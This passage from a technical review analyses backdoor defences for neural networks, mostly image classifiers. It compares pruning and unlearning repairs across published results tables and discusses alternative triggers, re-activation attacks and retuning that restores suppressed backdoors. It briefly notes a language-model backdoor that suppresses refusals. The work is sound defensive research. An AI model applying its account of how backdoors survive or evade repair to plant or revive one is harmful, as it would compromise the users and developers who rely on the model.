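| Filters deleted | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 100 |
| 11 | 92.8 | 95.5 |
| 23 | 92.8 | 81 |
| 41 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| 75 | 91.2 | 0 |
| 178 | 86.9 | 0 |

Deleting fewer than 1% of the filters removed the backdoor and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Over twelve attacks, RNP reduced the average attack success rate from 96.3% to 5.0% and accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. It deleted more filters, up to 155, for attacks that work on the features or learn their trigger.

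RNP reduces accuracy much more when the attacker poisons fewer images. Accuracy after RNP was 84.8% with 500 poisoned images instead of 5,000, and 56.3% with 250. (The paper labels the last case 0.05% of the data, but 250 of 50,000 images is 0.5%.) Li, Lyu and colleagues suggest that a low poisoning rate makes the backdoor's neurons harder to distinguish from the clean ones.

Results from other work suggest that these neurons are hard to find but not necessarily shared. Li, Jiang and Yi tested their own method, MNP, on the same kind of network and attack. MNP looks for filters whose weights are large compared with their contribution to clean predictions. With 250 poisoned images, it kept accuracy at 85.8% and left an ASR of 10.4%. With 500, it did better than RNP on both measures, at 88.3% and 3.3%. Much of the accuracy that RNP lost was therefore avoidable. At the usual poisoning rates,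 MNP deleted only 30 filters per model and reduced average ASR over ten attacks to 4.0%. Average accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.2%. (The printed starting average, 94.4%, does not match the ten results above it.)

### Gradient angles and surviving backdoors

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts which backdoors survive. They averaged the gradient separately over a batch of clean images and a batch of triggered ones, then calculated the angle between the two averages. The table lists 13 attacks by this angle, measured in a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, with the attack success rate (ASR) that remained after repair. Adversarial neuron pruning deletes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in their weights.

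| Attack | Angle | Fine-Pruning, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial pruning, CIFAR-10 | Fine-Pruning, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite of natural features | 43.0° | 91.3 | 94.9 | 67.1 |
| Reflection | 61.0° | 99.9 | 94.3 | 74.3 |
| Instagram filter | 62.4° | 0.6 | 3.5 | 77.8 |
| Generated style (DFST) | 64.5° | 0.1 | 16.5 | 64.9 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 65.4° | 1.9 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Hidden string | 70.0° | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
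| Input-aware | 70.7° | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 72.2° | 79.1 | 0.9 | 59.5 |
| Blended picture | 72.6° | 5.9 | 14.1 | 4.4 |
| Learned noise (LIRA) | 72.8° | 60.4 | 21.7 | 0.3 |
| Varying patch | 73.8° | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Trojan Attack | 75.2° | 1.9 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 78.8° | 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning works best against highly orthogonal attacks. The two attacks with the smallest angles fit this conclusion, since both survive both kinds of pruning on CIFAR-10. This is unsurprising for the composite trigger, which is made of ordinary features. For the other attacks, the angle predicts survival poorly. SIG and LIRA survive Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 at angles above 72°, while three attacks with angles between 62° and 66° do not. Across all 13 attacks, the rank correlation between the angle and the ASR left by Fine-Pruning on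 CIFAR-10 is only about −0.17.

Their other measure, linearity, only partly explains which attacks survive. It is the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit between changes in the inputs and outputs of the neurons most involved in the backdoor. SIG has a low score of 0.77, but LIRA scores 1.00. Survival also depends on the dataset. LIRA keeps an ASR of 60% on CIFAR-10 and loses almost all of it on GTSRB, while the Instagram filter does the opposite.

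Experiments that change one attack at a time support the hypothesis better. When the patch worked only on images of one chosen class, the angle fell to between 47° and 50°, and Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 7%, 9% or 50%, depending on the classes. When the attacker trained the model to be less confident about the target class, the angle fell from 79° to 66° and the remaining ASR rose from 3.7% to 13.8%. Poisoning fewer images hardly changed the angle, which was 79.0° at a poisoning rate of 10% and 77.9° at 1%. This is further reason to think RNP's losses at low poisoning rates came from choosing the wrong filters.

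### Shared neurons or badly chosen ones

A failure of pruning does not by itself show that the backdoor shares neurons with the clean task. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor in a vision transformer that depends on just two neurons, one in the first block and one in the last. Both are among the most active on clean images, ranking 1,535th and 1,523rd of the 1,536 in their layers, counting from the least active. Fine-Pruning deleted 644 other neurons and lost 4.5 points of accuracy, but left both in place. When the defender pruned 7% of the neurons, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 57.3% and ASR barely moved. Fine-Pruning misses the two neurons because it treats activity on clean images as a sign of importance, and an active neuron may contribute little to the right answer. Iwahana and colleagues note more generally that the rankings in existing pruning methods often agree poorly with TAC.

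Pruning can remove a backdoor even when the target depends on the image's true class. In an all-to-all attack with a patch, RNP reduced ASR from 92.2% to 1.2% and accuracy by only 0.1 points. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) argues that pruning should fail against such attacks because the model needs its ordinary neurons to recognise the true class first. But a separate group of neurons may well change the label, in which case deleting that group would be enough, even if recognition uses shared neurons.

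A mathematical argument for inseparability in *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) also proves less than it says. It treats the clean and backdoor tasks as one regularised least-squares problem with solution $\phi^*$. If a defender sets some coordinates to zero and refits the rest, giving $\phi'$, the joint loss rises by

$$\Delta L = (\phi'-\phi^*)^\top (C^\top C+\lambda I)(\phi'-\phi^*),$$

where $C$ holds the features of both tasks. The paper concludes that deleting shared coordinates harms both tasks. But the formula covers only their sum, which also rises when the deleted coordinates served the backdoor alone.

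Other experiments suggest that the backdoor and the clean task share neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. Pruning until accuracy dropped by four points left ASR unchanged in several settings and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others, with wide variation between runs. The proposed explanation is that the network learns the trigger with neurons that already recognise the target class. This is plausible for clean-label poison, but the defence ranked neurons for pruning by their activity on clean inputs, so it could also have missed a separate group of backdoor neurons.

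*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) reports mixed results from pruning a model that generates molecules. Pruning 20% of the neurons and then fine-tuning reduced ASR from 100% to 67%, while the share of clean outputs that were valid molecules stayed at 97%. Pruning 30% reduced ASR only to 54%, and the share of valid molecules fell to 86%. Part of the backdoor seems to have been separable from the model's normal function, and the rest much less so.

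Backdoors vary in how much they overlap with the neurons a model needs for its normal task. Ordinary poisoning often leaves a backdoor that a defender can remove by deleting a few dozen filters, provided they pick the right ones. Overlap is more likely when the trigger resembles natural features or when the attacker controls training, as a malicious client in federated learning does for its own updates. The planted behaviour may also matter. In *ToxScreen* (2026), deleting whole attention heads or layers from language models weakened a refusal-suppressing backdoor faster than it weakened the models' general ability. A backdoor that changes sentiment persisted under the same kinds of pruning, and in some cases grew stronger as the model deteriorated.

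## Whether unlearning avoids the accuracy loss

Pruning loses accuracy when the neurons it deletes also serve the ordinary task. Wehbi and colleagues argue that unlearning escapes this problem, and they chose it for SCRUB-FL partly for that reason. Their argument has four steps:

1. Deleting a neuron removes everything it does, including its contribution to clean predictions.
2. Unlearning keeps every neuron and only adjusts weights, so it can change how the network responds to the trigger and leave the rest alone.
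3. A preservation loss on clean examples protects the ordinary task in the meantime.
4. Unlearning therefore removes the backdoor without the accuracy loss that pruning causes.

The first step of the argument is true of deletion, but many pruning defences do more than delete. Fine-Pruning then trains the remaining network on clean images, which also adjusts weights.

Part of the second step is sound. Deleting a neuron has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, which unlearning can also do, so the best possible unlearning update is never worse than the best deletion. Whether a defender can find such an update depends on how the clean loss changes as the weights change.

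### What forgetting costs the clean task

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss on ordinary inputs, and suppose unlearning changes the parameters by $\Delta$. To second order,

$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \approx g^\top \Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H \Delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. A single gradient step on the forgetting loss, with learning rate $\eta$, has $\Delta = -\eta\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$. The clean loss then changes by

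$$-\eta\, g^\top \nabla L_{\text{forget}} + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\, \nabla L_{\text{forget}}^\top H\, \nabla L_{\text{forget}}.$$

If training has converged, $g$ is close to zero, so the first term is small and the rise in loss depends mainly on the curvature. Moving one weight by $\delta$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature for that weight. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 if the curvature is 10, but by only 0.0005 if it is 0.1.

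This gives entanglement a more exact meaning. Suppose the target-class score of a triggered image has to fall by $c$, and let $a$ be the gradient of that score with respect to the parameters. The update must satisfy $a^\top\Delta = -c$. If $H$ is positive definite, the cheapest update that does so raises the clean loss by

$$\frac{c^2}{2\,a^\top H^{-1} a}.$$

Suppose two weights have curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and let $c = 0.1$. If the triggered score depends only on the first weight, that weight has to move by 0.1, which raises the clean loss by 0.05. This is the kind of entanglement that reduces accuracy, because forgetting has to move a weight to which the clean task is sensitive. If the score depends equally on both weights, the least damaging update moves almost only the second and raises the clean loss by about 0.0005, even though the backdoor also depends on the first. But gradient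 descent on the forgetting loss alone would move each weight by 0.05 and raise the clean loss by about 0.0126, about 25 times the minimum.

A backdoor can therefore share weights with the clean task and still be removed with little loss of accuracy, provided something steers the update towards directions that barely affect the clean task. The preservation loss is supposed to do this, but it measures curvature only on the reference set, so the third step of the argument depends on that set. In the usual (Gauss–Newton) approximation, one image with $K$ possible classes constrains at most $K-1$ directions in parameter space. For CIFAR-10, 500 images constrain at most 4,500 directions, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. In all the other directions the preservation loss looks flat, even where the loss on unseen images is curved.

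### Causes other than shared neurons

Accuracy can also fall when the backdoor and the clean task use separate neurons. For instance, the trigger-like samples may contain ordinary features of a class, in which case training the model to forget them damages its recognition of that class.

The target class is most at risk of losing accuracy. *InstantForget* reports that the trigger shifts features in nearly the same direction that the model uses to recognise real members of that class. A repair can therefore reach a low attack success rate (ASR) by destroying the model's ability to recognise the class, and *InstantForget* recommends reporting target-class accuracy separately. Overall accuracy can hide this damage. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the test images, so a 38-point drop in the target class alone would produce the 3.8-point loss seen with SCRUB-FL. Damage can also affect the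 whole model. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), heavy pruning brought ASR below 50% in three object detectors, but only at levels where their performance on clean images had collapsed.

A small reference set also lowers accuracy. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied Fine-Pruning to CIFAR-10 models without a backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.3 points when the defender had all of it. The 1% sample is 500 images, the same size as the reference set in SCRUB-FL.

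Scarce data seems to hurt repairs that retrain weights more than repairs that delete neurons. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compared 16 defences with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. With fewer images, three of the four best fine-tuning methods lost much more accuracy, while accuracy changed little for BNP and ANP, two of the pruning methods it examined closely. Being able to adjust every weight is a disadvantage here because it gives the model more ways to overfit a handful of images.

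Training for too long also adds to the accuracy loss. In the formula above, doubling the distance the weights move in a given direction quadruples the harm to the clean task. Liu and colleagues call this problem over-unlearning, and BAERASER penalises parameter changes to try to limit it.

Finally, if the network uses batch normalisation, accuracy can fall even when the weights don't change. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. It keeps running averages of both during training and uses these at test time. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 4 on synthetic ones. If half of every training batch is synthetic, the running mean drifts to 2, and the layer then shifts that feature by the wrong amount on every clean test image. A defender can avoid this by freezing the averages or recomputing them on clean images afterwards.

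### Repairing models that have no backdoor

To separate these causes from the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor, Xu, Xu and Zhu train a second model with the same recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor, and then put it through the same repair. (Their software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero.) The table shows averages over up to eleven runs with a patch trigger on CIFAR-10.

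| Repair | Accuracy lost, backdoored model | Accuracy lost, clean twin | Twin's lead after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | 2.1 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 6.5 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| SAU | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| I-BAU | 3.9 | 5.7 | 0.2 |

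The two adversarial unlearning methods, SAU and I-BAU, lower the clean twin's accuracy by more than Fine-Pruning does. Entanglement with a backdoor can't be the reason, because the twin has no backdoor. Neural Cleanse shows a low accuracy loss on the twin because it often correctly found no backdoor and left the model unchanged. When Xu, Xu and Zhu forced it to repair the twin anyway, accuracy fell by 3.4 points.

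The twin starts about two points higher than the backdoored model, so it has more accuracy to lose. The last column allows for this by comparing the two models after repair. With SAU and I-BAU they end up less than one point apart, which suggests that any accuracy loss specific to the backdoor is small. With ANP, the twin's lead grows from 2 points to 6, as it would if pruning had deleted shared neurons. But the lead shrinks with Fine-Pruning and grows slightly with plain fine-tuning, which deletes no neurons. Xu, Xu and Zhu warn that they can't tell how much of these differences comes from removing the backdoor. A patch is also among the triggers that overlap least with the clean task, so entanglement may reduce accuracy more with other triggers.

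Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) also found heavy losses without a backdoor in *SoK*, a larger study of more than 3,000 experiments. On CIFAR-100, averaged over several architectures, models repaired with I-BAU had 39.6% clean accuracy with unpoisoned data, and between 38.2% and 40.2% at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. BadExpert, a defence that mostly preserves accuracy, scored 82.4% on the unpoisoned models. I-BAU's large loss therefore had almost nothing to do with the backdoor. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings on every dataset, which they say probably understates what several of the defences could do.

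Repair can also appear to preserve accuracy because the model was undertrained. BackdoorBench trains its models for 100 epochs, but for three attacks (WaNet, input-aware triggers and colour quantisation) its settings delay the first reduction in learning rate until epoch 100, so the reduction never takes effect. These models have not converged, the first-order term in the clean loss is no longer negligible, and almost any further training improves them. For WaNet, three repairs based on fine-tuning raised the clean twin's accuracy by 1.8 points on average. After Xu, Xu and Zhu corrected the schedule, the same repairs lowered it by 0.8 points. Of the 48 defence papers they read in full, two base a claim of no accuracy loss on these undertrained models. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* probably has the same problem for three of its eight attacks, since it uses BackdoorBench's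 default configurations.

Wehbi and colleagues did not run SCRUB-FL on a federated model trained without attackers, so nobody knows how much of its 4 to 5 point accuracy loss comes from unlearning the trigger. They define preserved accuracy by comparing the repaired model with one trained without attackers, but their results compare it with the attacked model. If the attack itself lowered accuracy, as the patch did in *TARE*, the gap between the repaired model and one trained without attackers is larger than the published loss.

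### Pruning and unlearning under equal conditions

Wehbi and colleagues' comparison on GTSRB weakens the claim that unlearning avoids the accuracy loss. Accuracy fell to 42.43% with Fine-Pruning, a drop they attribute to neuron entanglement, and to 37.26% with Neural Cleanse, whose repair they describe as targeted unlearning. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) likewise describes that repair as fine-tuning on images that carry the reconstructed trigger. Neural Cleanse also has a pruning variant, but if Wehbi and colleagues ran the version they describe, pruning cannot explain its larger loss.

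Zhu and colleagues' experiments allow a broader comparison because every method that needs data had the same 5% of the clean training images. The table averages their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 over two groups of attacks. Zhu and colleagues expect the clean-label attacks, SIG and Narcissus, to overlap strongly with the clean task. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent.

| Method | Type | Six other attacks | SIG and Narcissus |
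|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 89.9 / 99.7 | 90.0 / 99.6 |
| RNP | Pruning | 88.6 / 2.5 | 80.7 / 85.7 |
| ANP | Pruning | 85.9 / 2.2 | 85.5 / 54.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | Unlearning | 89.2 / 7.3 | 89.0 / 90.2 |
| I-BAU | Unlearning | 86.6 / 12.8 | 87.2 / 96.7 |
| SAU | Unlearning | 83.7 / 5.7 | 84.2 / 22.8 |
| BI-BAU | Unlearning | 87.4 / 1.4 | 80.3 / 1.4 |

In the first group, the pruning method RNP loses 1.3 points of accuracy and leaves an ASR of 2.5%. BI-BAU leaves a slightly lower ASR but loses twice as much accuracy, and SAU loses almost five times as much. Unlearning therefore doesn't generally preserve more accuracy than pruning when pruning can find the right neurons.

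The results differ for the two clean-label attacks, where RNP and BI-BAU both lose between nine and ten points of accuracy but only BI-BAU removes the backdoor. BI-BAU needed special settings for these attacks. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU preserve most of the model's accuracy because they leave the backdoor almost intact.

Better trigger-like samples would reduce the accuracy loss but probably not eliminate it. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real triggered images together with clean ones, which an ordinary defender could not do. Over ten attacks, average ASR fell to 0.4% and accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.4%. Accuracy with BI-BAU was 84.2% on the same attacks, so about half of its loss remains even with perfect samples.

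The remaining loss does not rise with entanglement as expected. It was 4.9 points for both Narcissus and the input-aware trigger, 2.1 for the patch and only 0.3 for Refool, which Zhu and colleagues count among the attacks that overlap most with the clean task. Some of the loss may come from fine-tuning on a small dataset. They could have checked this by repeating the procedure on a clean model.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* comes closest to supporting the claim that unlearning avoids the accuracy loss. It finds that in CLIP models the backdoor and ordinary knowledge occupy largely separate directions in weight space. When the defender knows the attack, subtracting the backdoor's direction removes the backdoor almost completely, but even then the model loses about 4% of its clean accuracy on average.

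Across the 288 attack scenarios in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, no pruning method beat Fine-Pruning's median accuracy, attack success rate and restored accuracy all at once. SAU and FT-SAM, which fine-tunes towards flat regions of the loss, lowered the attack success rate more reliably than plain fine-tuning but lost more accuracy. Both were still poor at restoring the correct labels of triggered images.

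### Reducing the loss

Importance-weighted penalties follow from the second-order formula. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, weights each parameter's squared change by its Fisher information $F_i$. If the model's probabilities are accurate, $F_i$ approximates the curvature of the clean loss, so the penalty is a simplified version of $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$. It penalises changes heavily in directions where the clean loss curves steeply and only lightly where it is flat. In BI-BAU's ablation, the terms that protect the clean task recovered more than three points of accuracy.

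The defender has to estimate $F_i$ on the reference set, so the penalty misses the same directions as the preservation loss. The penalty also protects the backdoor if every direction that weakens the backdoor is steep. Zhu and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight a hundredfold for the attacks with the most overlap.

Distillation gives the repaired model more information per image because the model learns from the original model's probabilities for all classes rather than from a single label. In some versions the images need no labels, so the defender can use many more of them. Wu, Zhu and colleagues used distillation to restore the federated model that subtraction had damaged.

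NAD, which trains the student to copy a teacher's internal features, has a more mixed record. In *TARE*, the clean twin lost only 0.3 points of accuracy. Abad and colleagues found NAD among the best methods on CIFAR-100, but accuracy collapsed when they applied it with default settings to ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. NAD also often fails to remove the backdoor, in which case a small loss of accuracy is little benefit. In *TARE*, NAD, plain fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning succeeded in one of 69 attempts between them on four triggers other than the patch.

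Stopping early limits how far the weights move. A defender can use Fine-Pruning's rule and stop unlearning once accuracy on held-out clean images has dropped by a set amount, but this limits only the drop in accuracy and does not ensure that the backdoor is removed. The held-out images also can't be used in the preservation loss. Even with 500 of them, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a two-point drop is hard to detect. Comparing the model's predictions on the same images before and after unlearning makes it easier.

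A defender who controls the original training could instead stop it early, before the model learns the backdoor. Schneider and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-1K with a separate random patch for each class. The model learned this backdoor only after about 70 epochs, when it had begun to overfit, so stopping earlier would have kept the backdoor out with little loss of accuracy. They then designed triggers that share parts across similar classes. The model learned these gradually throughout training, and stopping early enough to block them would also have lowered clean accuracy significantly. Early stopping is even less useful against ordinary single-target backdoors, which models often learn within the first few epochs.

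## Whether the backdoor is removed or only suppressed

Most of the attack success rates (ASR) reported so far measure only how often the attacker's original trigger still works after a repair. A repaired model can stop responding to that trigger and still contain most of the mechanism behind the backdoor. A different input may then activate the backdoor, or a little further training may restore it.

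### Three standards of removal

"Removed" can mean three different things, and each calls for its own test.

| Standard | Test |
|---|---|
| The original trigger no longer works | Measure ASR and restored accuracy with the original trigger |
| No other input reaches the same internal mechanism | Search for other inputs that lead to the target class, and check whether they use that mechanism |
| The backdoor does not return quickly after further training | Retune the model on a few poisoned images and measure ASR again |

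Each test needs a clean model for comparison, because a clean model can also appear to have a backdoor. It misclassifies some triggered images as the target class, adversarial perturbations can change its predictions to almost any class, and it will learn a backdoor if the retuning data contain enough poisoned samples. The repaired model should do no worse than the clean one.

A repair can meet one standard and miss another, as a hypothetical neuron illustrates. The neuron outputs $h = \max(0, s-b)$, where $s$ is the trigger's signal strength and $b$ is a threshold, and it adds $vh$ points to the target class's score. In the backdoored model, $b=1$ and $v=2$, so the original trigger, with $s=5$, adds 8 points. The table shows the points added after three repairs. For the last column, the model takes one gradient step, with a learning rate of 0.1, on a triggered image labelled with the target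 class.

| Repair | Original trigger ($s=5$) | Stronger pattern ($s=10$) | Original trigger after one retuning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Set $v$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Erase the incoming weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold stops the original trigger but not a stronger pattern. Setting $v$ to zero stops both, but the neuron still detects the trigger, so a single training step raises $v$ to 0.4 and restores 1.6 points. Removing the neuron's incoming weights stops it from detecting anything, and the network would have to learn the trigger from scratch, as a clean network would. The attack success rate with the original trigger is the same after all three repairs.

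### Alternative triggers

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues argue that defenders concentrate too much on the trigger itself. They describe a backdoor as a region of feature space that many different inputs can reach. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features that the network passes to its final layer. The backdoor direction is the average shift that the trigger causes, scaled to length 1:

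$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert},$$

where $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the mean features of the same images with and without the trigger. In a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, they moved the features of 100 clean images along $d$. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% after 60% of the shift that the trigger produces, and to nearly 100% after the full shift.

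Their feature-guided attack looks for an image $x'$ close to $x$ that maximises

$$-\ell\bigl(t, f(x')\bigr) + \beta\,\bigl\langle \varphi(x'), d\bigr\rangle.$$

The first term alone would give an ordinary targeted adversarial attack. The second term rewards movement in the backdoor direction. Abad, Franch and colleagues call the results alternative triggers. They tested them on CIFAR-10 models repaired with BAN or neural attention distillation (NAD). The table gives success rates in per cent, and chance is about 10%.

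| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Warp | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blended picture | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Input-aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

In another experiment, the defender had the real trigger and fine-tuned the models on triggered images with correct labels. The original trigger's success rate then fell to about chance level, except for input-aware backdoors. Alternative triggers found before the repair often still worked, and a new search on the repaired models found strong ones again.

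### The missing comparison with clean models

These results show that the repaired models are still easy to fool, but they do not show that the backdoor is the reason. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested clean models only with the original triggers, which did no better than chance. They do not report results for the feature-guided attack on a clean model. Adversarial perturbations also fool clean classifiers, and much of the 63 to 87% might therefore appear without a backdoor.

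The size of the perturbations makes this more likely. In the main experiments, each pixel could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. The tables for BAN and NAD give no limit, and the default elsewhere in the paper is 8. The input-aware results suggest the limit was above 8, because an ordinary targeted attack limited to 8 succeeded on only 22% of images even before repair. If the limit was 32, both repairs made the models harder to attack, since the feature-guided attack had succeeded on 92 to 100% of images before repair.

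Guiding the attack towards the backdoor direction doesn't seem to help either. At a limit of 32, the ordinary targeted attack did at least as well as the guided one in all twelve combinations of dataset and trigger on ResNet-18. Abad, Franch and colleagues take this as a sign that both attacks reach the same region, and they find that the guided perturbations align better with $d$. But the guided attack rewards alignment, so it would probably increase alignment in any model. The direction also may not be specific to the backdoor, since moving features towards the average of any class should raise the probability of that class, even in a clean network.

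The perturbations also differ from image to image, so they do not meet the definition of a trigger-like sample, which requires one transformation that works on most images. Abad, Franch and colleagues leave the search for a universal alternative trigger to future work.

In another experiment, the models were fine-tuned on alternative triggers with correct labels. For patches, warps and blended pictures on CIFAR-10, those same triggers still succeeded on 96 to 99% of images, and triggers found by a new search did about as well. The text describes this as a failure to remove the original trigger, but the tables give results for the alternative ones, so it is unknown whether the original still worked. A clean model might well give the same result, because training on a fixed set of adversarial examples usually offers little protection against new ones.

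Experiments by Qiao and colleagues give firmer support to the idea that one backdoor has many triggers. In these experiments, each patch was a single pattern used for all images.

### Making the original trigger work again

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) included clean models in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. Their attack keeps the original trigger and adds the same small perturbation to every image to make the trigger work again. The perturbation changes each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale. On CIFAR-10, averaged over seven backdoor attacks and six repairs, the original trigger succeeded on 17.0% of images and the perturbed one on 93.9% when the attacker could read the model's parameters. An attacker who could only query the model reached 59.9%.

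The next table compares repaired models with clean ones, in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Clean, parameters known | Repaired, parameters known | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |

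With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack works almost as well on a model that never had a backdoor as on a repaired one. The averages for repaired models include Neural Cleanse and NAD, which had left the original trigger with average success rates of 57% and 29%. Without those two, the averages fall to 92.2% when the attacker knows the parameters and 58.5% when the attacker uses queries, compared with 85.0% and 57.0% for clean models. Models repaired with I-BAU were no more vulnerable than clean ones when the attacker knew the parameters (84.8%), and models repaired with SAU were less vulnerable to queries (43.2%).

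The evidence is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the repaired models were 31 points more vulnerable to attackers who knew the parameters and 27 points more vulnerable to query-based attacks. Part of the backdoor probably survives in these models, although failed repairs may again explain some of the gap.

In a third version, the attacker prepares the perturbation on other repaired models and never queries the victim. Average success rates ranged from 70% to nearly 100%, but no comparison with clean models is given. The printed results for FT-SAM are identical to the known-parameter results for I-BAU in all seven rows, probably because of a copying error.

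Zhu, Liang and Wu also examined the inside of the repaired models. They select the neurons with the largest trigger-activated change (TAC) and measure how similar these neurons' activations remain to those in the backdoored model. With $S^{(l)}$ for the similarity at layer $l$ of $L$, the backdoor existence coefficient is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}} - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

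The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. It was particularly high after FST, a repair that resets the final layer and fine-tunes the network, although the attack success rate had fallen to 2.4%. It was lower after SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. For most attacks, the perturbed trigger succeeded more often when the coefficient was higher.

A high coefficient does not prove a usable backdoor remains. The repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, while the clean model comes from a separate training run, so some similarity would remain even after complete removal. Measuring the coefficient on a model repaired with the real trigger would show how much similarity to expect.

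### Retuning

The clearest evidence comes from Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They fine-tuned repaired CIFAR-10 models for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten carried the trigger and the target label. They did the same to clean models and to models they had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels. The table gives ASR, in per cent, before and after this fine-tuning. The last column is for an attack that leaves the poisoned images' labels unchanged.

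| Model | Patch | Blended noise | Hidden string | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 8.1 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 0.8 / 1.3 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.9 / 1.1 | 3.4 / 4.9 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 4.2 / 100 | 0.3 / 54.9 | 0.4 / 82.7 | 0.9 / 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 / 100 | 5.8 / 100 | 1.6 / 94.0 | 2.5 / 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 / 100 | 2.0 / 78.9 | 4.8 / 72.2 | 3.1 / 97.9 |
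| FST | 0.8 / 100 | 0.8 / 99.9 | 0.6 / 85.5 | 0.4 / 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 / 100 | 0.0 / 99.8 | 2.5 / 68.6 | 2.6 / 100 |
| Path-aware minimisation (PAM) | 1.1 / 3.9 | 1.7 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 3.3 | 4.9 / 8.3 |

Before retuning, ASR was below 6% in every model. Afterwards, it was between 55% and 100% in the models treated with the five existing repairs, while it stayed below 9% in the clean models. The models repaired with the real trigger also started from backdoored weights, so that starting point alone cannot explain the difference. However, their repair trained them to respond correctly to this particular trigger, and the retuning test used only that trigger.

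The result depends heavily on the number of poisoned images. Min and colleagues used five for the patch and note that ten would have raised ASR substantially in a clean model too. The test therefore shows that repaired models relearn the backdoor faster than clean ones. In practice, this difference matters most when the attacker can slip only a few examples into later training. Malicious clients in federated learning can supply hundreds, and a clean model would then soon learn the backdoor as well.

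To explain the result, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored one. For the existing repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 20% once the backdoored model made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. For the model repaired with the real trigger, ASR stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. They conclude that the existing repairs leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model.

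PAM, their own method, tries to move the model further away. It fine-tunes on clean images and BTI-DBF's synthesised ones, minimising

$$\ell\Bigl(y,\ f\bigl(x;\ \theta + \rho\,\tfrac{\theta_b-\theta}{\lVert\theta_b-\theta\rVert}\bigr)\Bigr),$$

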